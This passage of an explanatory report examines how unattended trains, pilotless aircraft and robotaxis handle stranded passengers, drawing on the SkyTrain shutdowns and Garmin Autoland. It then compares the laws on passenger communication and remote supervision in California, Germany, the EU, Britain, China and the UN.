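On both days, passengers began to force the doors after about 30 minutes. It was over 20°C outside, and the older cars had no air conditioning. In the first shutdown, staff promised news in 15 minutes, then in another 15, and poor loudspeakers made these announcements hard to hear. In the second, staff could not make announcements for part of the time. Some cars had windows that passengers could open, but many may not have known this.

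Each time passengers forced a door, they could get onto the elevated track and touch a live rail, so the control centre had to cut the power to that section. This also cut the ventilation in every train there, giving more people a reason to leave. Staff could not restore the power until they had checked that the track was clear. McNeil Management Services noted that people walking out can extend a five- or ten-minute delay to hours.

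A staff rule caused further delay by allowing only one train to be driven by hand at a time, even when attendants had reached several. Trains normally run so close together that nearly half were probably at platforms on 21 July, leaving about 30 between stations. If each took five minutes to move, moving them one at a time would have taken two and a half hours. With enough attendants driving at once, most passengers could have reached a platform before anyone forced a door.

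Nobody was injured in either shutdown, and the inquiry took this as proof that the system was safe. That is partly fair, because SkyTrain has a walkway beside the track, the trains around the walkers had stopped, and people behaved calmly. But both evacuations happened in summer daylight, and the inquiry recommended lighting the edge of the walkway.

Gary McNeil, the retired Toronto transit executive who led the inquiry, said passengers had to feel confident that staff would resolve a shutdown quickly, according to Cloverdale Reporter's *SkyTrain shutdowns review spawns $71 million in planned upgrades*. His 20 recommendations included:

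- letting attendants drive several trains by hand at once
- having staff reach a stopped train in about 20 minutes, before passengers usually start to leave
- adding software that restarts trains automatically after a computer failure
- giving critical equipment its own backup power, and doing work on it only when no passengers are travelling
- improving the loudspeakers, starting with those on the trains

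SkyTrain had already begun making announcements every two or three minutes during delays. McNeil supported this but warned against repeating a canned message, since passengers want facts that help them plan.

TransLink (2014), the transport authority, accepted all 20 recommendations. By June 2016 it had carried out nine, including the change to the manual driving rule, according to Pachal's local blog (2016). It was still preparing the business case for automatic restart. Mass Transit's *TransLink completes modernization of 1980s-era SkyTrain technology* (2021) reports 280 new information screens and more than 1,400 new speakers at stations. Daily Hive's *$79 million upgrade of SkyTrain's digital signs, speakers, and CCTV now complete* also reports over 1,200 station cameras. These help people on platforms, but McNeil had prioritized the speakers on trains because passengers there are most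 vulnerable.

Rewriting the driving rule cost almost nothing, less than any other change, and was probably the most useful. It let staff take passengers to a station without waiting for the computers.

### Aircraft with no pilot at the controls

The EHang EH216-S, made in China, has two seats, sixteen propellers and no flight controls for its passengers. It flies a route that staff have prepared, and people in a ground centre monitor the flight. China's aviation regulator certified the design in October 2023 and in March 2025 gave two companies permission to carry paying passengers.

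If a passenger sees smoke or falls ill, the ground centre has to learn about it and choose a response. The passenger is in much the same position as someone in a robotaxi, but cannot get out. The aircraft also cannot stop and wait, because a multi-propeller aircraft uses its battery even while hovering. The EH216-S can stay up for only about 25 minutes. If a flight starts with enough charge for 20 minutes and the planned trip takes eight, passengers and staff have at most 12 minutes to deal with a problem. The aircraft therefore needs suitable landing places along the route and the ability to reach one if the connection fails.

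Garmin Autoland is an emergency system for small aircraft that normally have a pilot, and it lets the passengers survive if the pilot collapses. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, and in some aircraft, such as the Epic E1000 AX, passengers can do so from several places in the cabin (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX*). It also starts by itself if the pilot stops using the controls for a certain time or the cabin loses pressure.

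Autoland then picks an airport, flies there, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. On the way, it broadcasts its position and plans over the radio. It keeps the occupants informed through displays and recorded speech, and gives them exit instructions after landing, according to SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*. Passengers do not have to describe the emergency or make any decision except to press the button.

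Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, in a Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen, Colorado. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that the aircraft lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The two pilots, who were the only people on board, put on oxygen masks and remained conscious. Autoland started automatically and landed the aircraft safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

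The pilots could have taken over, because a pilot can switch Autoland off at any time, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. The operator said they left it on because they were in icy cloud over mountains and did not know why the pressure had dropped. The operator also mentioned the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function". The pilots would have had to give up all of Autoland's help to regain normal control, so they watched it and stayed ready to intervene.

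Autoland's radio messages gave controllers the runway and an estimated landing time, but also wrongly announced "pilot incapacitation". The software had detected a loss of cabin pressure but could not detect whether the pilots were conscious, and it used a message that fitted the usual reason for an emergency landing. Another pilot heard one of the crew on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through a mask, but the tower controller believed that the aircraft had no working radio. The message "Emergency landing after loss of cabin pressure" would have been accurate and just as useful to the controllers.

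The mistake probably did little harm in this case. The controllers expected the pilots to be unconscious, so they cleared the runway and closed the airport to other traffic, which was a sensible precaution anyway. They did not need the aircraft to act on a reply, because they could move everyone else out of its way.

*Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the system is now available on more than 15 models. The landing near Denver remains the only recorded activation in a real emergency, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026). One success cannot establish how reliable Autoland is, although Garmin also had to test it extensively for certification. The landing also does not show how well frightened passengers would find the button and follow the instructions, because only pilots were on board.

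### Five conditions that a street rarely meets

These vehicles manage with little dialogue because their surroundings do part of the work. Five conditions account for most of the difference:

| | Closed track | Known safe place to stop | How fast staff arrive | Central control | Simple, reliable channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Yes | Usually wherever it is | Within about an hour | Hardly needed | Alarm button and tested voice line |
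| Unattended train | Yes | The next station | Three minutes in Yokohama; target of 20 in Vancouver | Over every train on the line | Intercom, but Vancouver's announcements failed |
| EH216-S | No, but it keeps to planned routes | Prepared landing sites | After landing | Over its own flights | Depends on the ground centre |
| Autoland | No, but controllers clear the way | A suitable runway | Crews can be waiting | Over other air traffic | One button and recorded messages |
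| Robotaxi | No | Depends on the street | Nearly two hours for some in Wuhan | Over its own fleet only | Buttons and calls, which failed some passengers in Wuhan |

A vehicle doesn't need all five advantages. A lift can do without central control and quick rescue because it runs in a closed shaft and is safe where it stops. An aircraft using Autoland cannot stop in the air, but controllers can give it an empty runway. The fewer of these advantages a vehicle has, the more it depends on its own automated decisions and on quick communication between passengers and staff.

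The conditions also vary along a robotaxi's route. A car stopped in a parking bay is fairly similar to a stuck lift, and a passenger can reasonably wait there for help, but not in the middle lane of an elevated road. An operator could bring streets closer to railway conditions by choosing routes with frequent places to pull over. If there is a usable lay-by every 500 metres, a car travelling at 40 km/h is never more than about 45 seconds from the next one. Unlike a metro platform, however, a lay-by may be blocked by other drivers' parked cars.

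Fast rescue is much harder to copy. SkyTrain had about 40 attendants on duty for 49 kilometres of line. If they were spread evenly, one would always have been within about 600 metres of a stopped train. Halving the distance to the nearest attendant takes twice as many people along a line, but four times as many across a city. A robotaxi company therefore cannot promise railway response times at a similar cost unless it operates only in a small area or along a few corridors.

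In Yokohama, dispatchers could halt every other train, whereas robotaxi staff cannot stop a lorry approaching from behind. But central control also creates dangers. In Vancouver, one mistake at the control centre stopped every train. Remote staff can also act on incomplete information. In 2021, an earthquake derailed a driverless train on another Japanese line. About ten minutes later, a dispatcher turned the power back on to move the train remotely, which caused sparks and smoke under the floor.

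The alarm line is the easiest feature for robotaxis to copy from lifts. If a lift tests its line every three days, the line may be broken for up to three days before anyone finds out. A robotaxi could test its line before every ride and refuse the booking if the test fails. It could also redirect calls that go unanswered for 45 seconds, as American lifts must, to a second centre with its own staff and power supply.

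Vancouver's experience also suggests that field crews should aim to arrive before passengers give up waiting. SkyTrain passengers waited about 30 minutes, but car passengers may wait much less because they can easily open the door. Passengers will probably wait longer if they hear regular, factual announcements.

The Yokohama train reported the commands it had received, and everyone treated this as a report of what it was doing. A robotaxi should therefore compare its commands with independent measurements of its movement and stop if the two disagree. Its designers should also test the complete vehicle with individual wires, sensors and connections disabled, even if every part has worked well in another model.

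## What does the law require?

Some of the main laws on driverless cars require a voice link between passengers and staff, while others leave this to the company or to the conditions of a permit. None sets a time limit comparable to the 45-second limit on unanswered calls in the American lift code.

The table compares the law as of December 2026 on five points: whether passengers must have a voice link to staff, whether they must be able to stop the vehicle, whether a particular person must supervise it, how quickly staff must respond, and what must happen if the link fails. It leaves out China's mandatory standard and a new United Nations regulation because neither is in force yet.

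| | Voice link | Passenger stop control | Supervisor | Response time | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Not in the deployment rules | Trained remote assistants, with no minimum number | 30 seconds for emergency officials, none for passengers | The company describes its backup |
| US federal law | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
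| Germany | Follows from the duty to contact passengers | A matter for vehicle approval | A natural person | "Immediately" after a minimal risk stop | The car must stop |
| EU, 2022 text | Yes, if the safety concept relies on remote staff | Yes | Remote staff are optional | None in seconds | General duty to handle faults safely |
| UK, 2024 Act | Not in the Act | Not in the Act | A licensed operator, once that part of the scheme starts | None in the Act | Not in the Act |

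The laws differ partly because they regulate different things. The EU approves vehicles, Germany also puts duties on the people who run them, and Britain issues permits for services. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive without a driver, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry paying passengers in it.

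### Thirty seconds for the police

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies that carry passengers to certify that passengers and staff can communicate with each other if a failure or another dangerous condition arises. The company must monitor the link continuously, using a redundant network, and describe what the car will do if the link is lost. The DMV adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026, and the parts on emergency response took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology law.

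The duties towards police, fire and ambulance crews are much more exact:

- A dedicated hotline must have enough staff to pick up calls within 30 seconds.
- An official standing near the car must be able to reach staff through a voice device, also within 30 seconds.
- Those staff must have "situational awareness" of the car.
- Staff must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.
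- Within two minutes of an emergency message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

The duties build on the California Legislature's *AB 1777*, which the governor approved in September 2024. Police officers can issue a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to forward the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority. The regulation sets no fine for the notice.

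Passengers have no right to an answer within 30 seconds or to reach someone who can affect the car. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, whose definitions also apply to commercial service, counts customer support as a form of "remote operations support". A company can therefore connect a passenger to an agent who cannot see the road or command the car, but it must connect a police officer outside the same car to someone who can do both.

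One reason to treat police officers and passengers differently is that officers rarely call without cause, whereas passengers also call about lost phones and wrong drop-off points. Answering all those passenger calls within 30 seconds would require a lot of staff. But most robotaxis already have an emergency button or prompt separate from ordinary help, so a regulator could apply the time limit to emergency calls alone.

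### The passenger clause and the night in Wuhan

The key words of the California rule are "a method to enable two-way communication for purposes of providing remote operations support". The outage in Wuhan, where California law did not apply, is a good test of what the clause would have achieved.

One passenger reached an agent within 20 seconds of pressing the SOS button. This would have satisfied the clause, and even the 30-second limit for the police, but the agent could not get the car moving.

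The clause might have helped the passenger who needed more than 20 calls. A button that disconnects the call doesn't enable communication, and a company that monitors its link should notice the failure. However, the company certifies the link when it applies for its permit, and Apollo Go could presumably have certified a working button and phone number in good faith before the outage. The clause also sets no numerical threshold for distinguishing a busy evening from a breach. The DMV would have to rely on its general power to restrict a service that poses an unreasonable risk.

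Some passengers in Wuhan remained in their cars for nearly two hours. California requires companies to describe how they will deal with a car that has reached a minimal risk condition, including what each staff member will do. The rule sets no arrival time, so "We will send a crew" might be enough.

In San Francisco the link worked, but remote assistants were late in answering the cars' requests. Companies must now tell the DMV how they decide how many assistants to have available, but Waymo could have described its method accurately and still had too few assistants free on 20 December. The new rules would have been more help to the fire crews, who could have demanded an answer within 30 seconds and ordered the fleet to stay away from the blacked-out districts.

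A stronger clause would require the company to answer emergency calls within a set time, connect them to someone who could stop the car or send a crew, and report the calls it missed. But using the same time limit in every situation would be expensive. Suppose 100 passengers call at once and each call takes three minutes. To answer them all within 30 seconds, the company needs 100 agents, because no agent will finish one call in time to take another. With a five-minute limit, it needs 50, since each agent can take a second call. A regulator could require 30 seconds on ordinary days and five minutes during a fleet-wide failure.

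### Who may answer the car

California sets stricter rules for remote staff who control the car more directly. A remote driver must have held a licence for three years with no more than one violation point, must not have caused an accident that injured someone, and must have no drink- or drug-driving conviction in the past ten years. A remote assistant needs a valid licence, training, and a separate certificate for each type of request. Assistants must also be able to bring the car to a controlled stop in its path, so a company can't limit them to answering the car's questions.

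The company must record where each assistant's licence was issued, but the rules do not require an American licence. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines therefore appear to qualify, although Senator Markey has objected to their licences.

Markey (2026) wrote to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) on 31 March, urging it to investigate remote assistance. He argued that companies' policies, standards and qualifications vary widely. Missy Cummings has also called for federal action to make sure that operators have backup staff for catastrophic failures.

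They are right that someone should check, but variety alone is a weak argument for uniform rules. A company whose cars request help twice a day needs fewer people than one whose cars request it every hour. Requiring both to employ the same number of assistants per car would give neither much reason to improve its software. Cummings's point about catastrophic failures is harder to answer with flexible rules, because each company chooses its own staffing method and nobody has to test whether it would work in a blackout. A supervised drill would provide that test.

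### What companies must reveal, and to whom

When Markey asked how often cars need help, Waymo and Tesla called the figures trade secrets. California now requires companies to give its DMV some related information. A company's application must cover response times for remote assistance, and the average and maximum delay between the car and the company's staff. After deployment, the company must also send the DMV a quarterly report on vehicles that became immobilised.

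This is an improvement since 2023, when San Francisco's transport agency complained that no such duty existed. But the reports go to the DMV, and the deployment rules don't require anyone to publish them or to count the passenger calls that went unanswered.

The CPUC rejected a similar argument for secrecy on 3 December 2026. Companies including Tesla had opposed publishing where their cars can operate, and Tesla argued that this would reveal trade secrets. Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026) reports that the commission voted 5–0 to make a few high-level details public but no deeper technical ones. The same compromise would work for the number of emergency calls and the slowest answer times.

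The CPUC also has the most direct control over passenger safety. It grants a driverless permit only to a company with a complete passenger safety plan. In CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), a draft approval of Waymo's San Francisco service, staff found that Waymo's plan "reasonably addresses its proposed service". The commission can also send a plan back. Waymo filed a new plan in January 2026 to expand its service, received feedback and at one point had its request suspended, according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026). In August, Waymo announced that it had approval, which should cover 18 counties.

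In that plan, Waymo describes 60 seconds as its typical answer time, not a maximum, so a passenger who waited ten minutes could hardly claim that Waymo had broken a promise. The CPUC could set a maximum answer time as a condition of the permit, without new legislation.

The December decision also affects purpose-built cars such as Tesla's Cybercab. A company that introduces a new type of vehicle must file an updated plan for informing passengers and obtaining their consent. Tesla supported telling riders in advance that they would get such a car but opposed requiring their separate consent, and the commission did not add that requirement for now. Consent would add little protection, because a passenger cannot tell from an app whether staff will answer during a power cut.

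### Bans and fines

California can act quickly once it considers a service dangerous. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November 2026 after recent incidents. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard", which its rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue until an investigation is complete. A company can request a hearing, which the DMV must normally hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in place until then.

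This power protects passengers from the road where the trouble began, but it does not make staff answer sooner on the roads that remain open.

Cities have mainly asked for duties towards their emergency crews. From 2028, a new state law, SB 1246, will also let local authorities impose fines of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The law also requires operators to provide stronger support.

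If all 60 cars that people moved in San Francisco had qualified for the maximum fine, the total would have been $600,000. That is enough to make extra field crews worth considering. But 30 minutes is a very long time to wait for an ambulance, and a car that blocks one for 20 minutes stays below the threshold. The penalty also does not help a passenger stranded in a traffic lane unless an emergency crew needs the road.

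### A letter from Washington

No U.S. federal rule requires a robotaxi to have a voice link for passengers. NHTSA regulates vehicle safety and requires companies to report crashes, so it does not normally learn of an unanswered call from a passenger unless the car also hits something.

NHTSA's most pointed intervention so far is a letter to developers of driverless cars, dated 8 July 2026. In it, NHTSA (2026) first praised the technology and listed its efforts to help, including a new policy framework and the removal of "redundant red tape", then addressed cars that interfere with emergency crews. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, called the failure to detect and respond to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

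News reports differ on how forceful the letter was. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* describes it as a directive with an end-of-July deadline, but adds that it specified no penalties. Claims Journal reports only that the agency would schedule meetings by then to ask for solutions. NHTSA called the letter a "call to action", which fits Claims Journal's milder account.

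The phrase "functional insufficiency" may still matter because NHTSA can require a recall when a vehicle has a safety defect. A company would find it harder to argue that blocking an ambulance is merely an inconvenience once the regulator has described it as a failure of the system. The agency has also announced work on safety standards for automated vehicles, but standards usually take years. The published excerpts of the letter concern emergency crews, not passengers.

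The hotline bill in Congress has the same focus. It was still a proposal when Holland & Knight described it in July. California already has a similar hotline rule, so the bill would mainly help cities in other states.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany comes closest to giving passengers a right to hear from someone. Since 2021, its Road Traffic Act has required each driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a natural person who can switch off the driving function and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously, but when the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must immediately contact the people inside and take any steps necessary for road safety.

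In California the company must provide a way to communicate, but the passenger normally has to start the conversation. In Germany the supervisor must contact the passenger, which helps if the passenger is unconscious, cannot find the button or doesn't know that anything is wrong. If the German rule had applied on the ring road in Wuhan, this duty would have begun as soon as each car stopped.

"Immediately" translates the German word *unverzüglich*, which the civil code defines as without culpable delay. This leaves room for excuses. If 100 cars stop at once and a supervisor reaches the last passenger after an hour, the delay may not be the supervisor's fault. But the vehicle's keeper must also ensure that the supervisor's tasks get done, so a passenger could argue that the keeper employed too few people, and a court would have to decide how many were enough.

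German law also requires a vehicle to put itself into a minimal risk condition if the radio link to its supervisor breaks. Its definition of that condition is stricter than SAE's because the vehicle must stop at the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. A car that can still drive and sense its surroundings should therefore probably leave a middle lane before stopping.

Under this rule, a car that loses its link must stop, and its supervisor must then contact the passengers, even though the link normally used to reach them has failed. A separate phone line might solve this problem for one car. But if a network fails across a whole city, every car must stop and every supervisor must call, perhaps over the same network. The duty is sensible for single breakdowns, but it doesn't ensure that supervisors can reach passengers in an event like Wuhan's.

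### The EU's stop request

The EU regulates driverless vehicles mainly through Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the technical conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. As adopted in 2022, it requires that passengers be able to request a stop, called a minimal risk manoeuvre, and get out once the vehicle has stopped. The driving system decides how to stop, as it does with the American companies' pull-over controls. California's deployment rules do not require a control for requesting a stop.

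If the manufacturer's safety concept relies on a remote operator, passengers must have a way to communicate with that person. The operator may support the driving system but may not drive the vehicle. A manufacturer could avoid the communication requirement by designing its vehicle to work without remote staff. This flexibility makes sense for driving, but less sense for passengers, who may need help for other reasons, such as illness.

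### Britain leaves it to the permit

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a licensing scheme that will give operators general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on journeys with no driver. This broad duty could cover a passenger's collapse as well as a flat tyre. The government has planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

Until then, companies can carry passengers under a separate permit for automated passenger services. The Act itself does not require these services to have a voice link, a stop control or a maximum answer time, but the government can attach conditions to a permit. Permit holders must publish reports on the steps they take to meet the needs of older and disabled passengers and to safeguard passengers generally. A company could meet that duty by listing its precautions without reporting how often they failed.

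In London, the government can issue a permit only if Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, consents. The London Assembly notes that TfL has promised guidance on how it will decide but has given no date. The Assembly's transport committee wants the guidance to require clear plans for passenger safety, accessibility, data sharing and work with the emergency services. It also wants the government to give TfL the power to license the services itself, as TfL does for taxis.

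Requiring a plan is worthwhile, since the committee found the companies' safety proposals unconvincing. But California already requires plans, and this has not led to an enforceable limit on how long passengers wait for an answer. TfL would get more from its one chance to consent by asking for results, such as those from a test in which passengers who cannot speak press the emergency button late on a Saturday night.

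Whether to give TfL the licensing power is a harder choice. TfL knows the streets and could use the power to respond to complaints after the service starts, whereas consent gives it a say mainly at the beginning. But if every British city wrote its own rules, a company might need different equipment in each. National minimum standards for the link, with local conditions on stopping places and field crews, would avoid most of that problem.

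### China's ratio and the UN's draft

China's mandatory national standard for automated driving systems is due to take effect on 1 July 2027. It covers what manufacturers build, so the rules for running a robotaxi service will still matter for staffing and calls. Robotaxis currently operate under local permits, and the authorities showed by freezing new licences after Wuhan that they can stop the industry's growth without waiting for a standard.

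China's national guidance sets a minimum ratio of remote staff to cars, unlike the Western laws. In December 2023 its transport ministry issued trial guidelines that allowed fully automated taxis to use remote safety officers if the city government agreed, with at least one officer for every three cars. At that ratio, Waymo's 3,000 cars would need 1,000 officers on duty at a time, compared with its roughly 70 remote assistants.

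At that ratio, 100 stopped cars would have at least 34 officers. If the phones worked and each conversation took three minutes, the officers could speak to every passenger within nine minutes. These conversations would not have moved any cars, however, and the ratio becomes harder to justify as cars need less help.

The UN regulation may eventually make the rules more uniform. A UN forum approved it in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes its common safety requirements and shared method for checking vehicles. The regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation.

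The draft did not become law when the forum approved it. The United Nations (2026) received it from the responsible committee on 28 July, and countries have six months from the formal notice to object, so it cannot count as adopted before late January 2027. It would have no direct force in San Francisco or Wuhan because it belongs to a 1958 agreement that the United States and China have not joined.

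Under the draft, a driving system must have ways to detect and respond to instructions from police officers and others who direct traffic. In April 2026 Britain proposed an explanatory note with examples of these instructions, such as pulling over, moving out of the way and avoiding a particular road. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), manufacturers could meet the requirement through remote intervention or by letting the officer drive. Letting the officer drive worked for the ambulance in Austin. Remote intervention would again depend on someone being free to answer.
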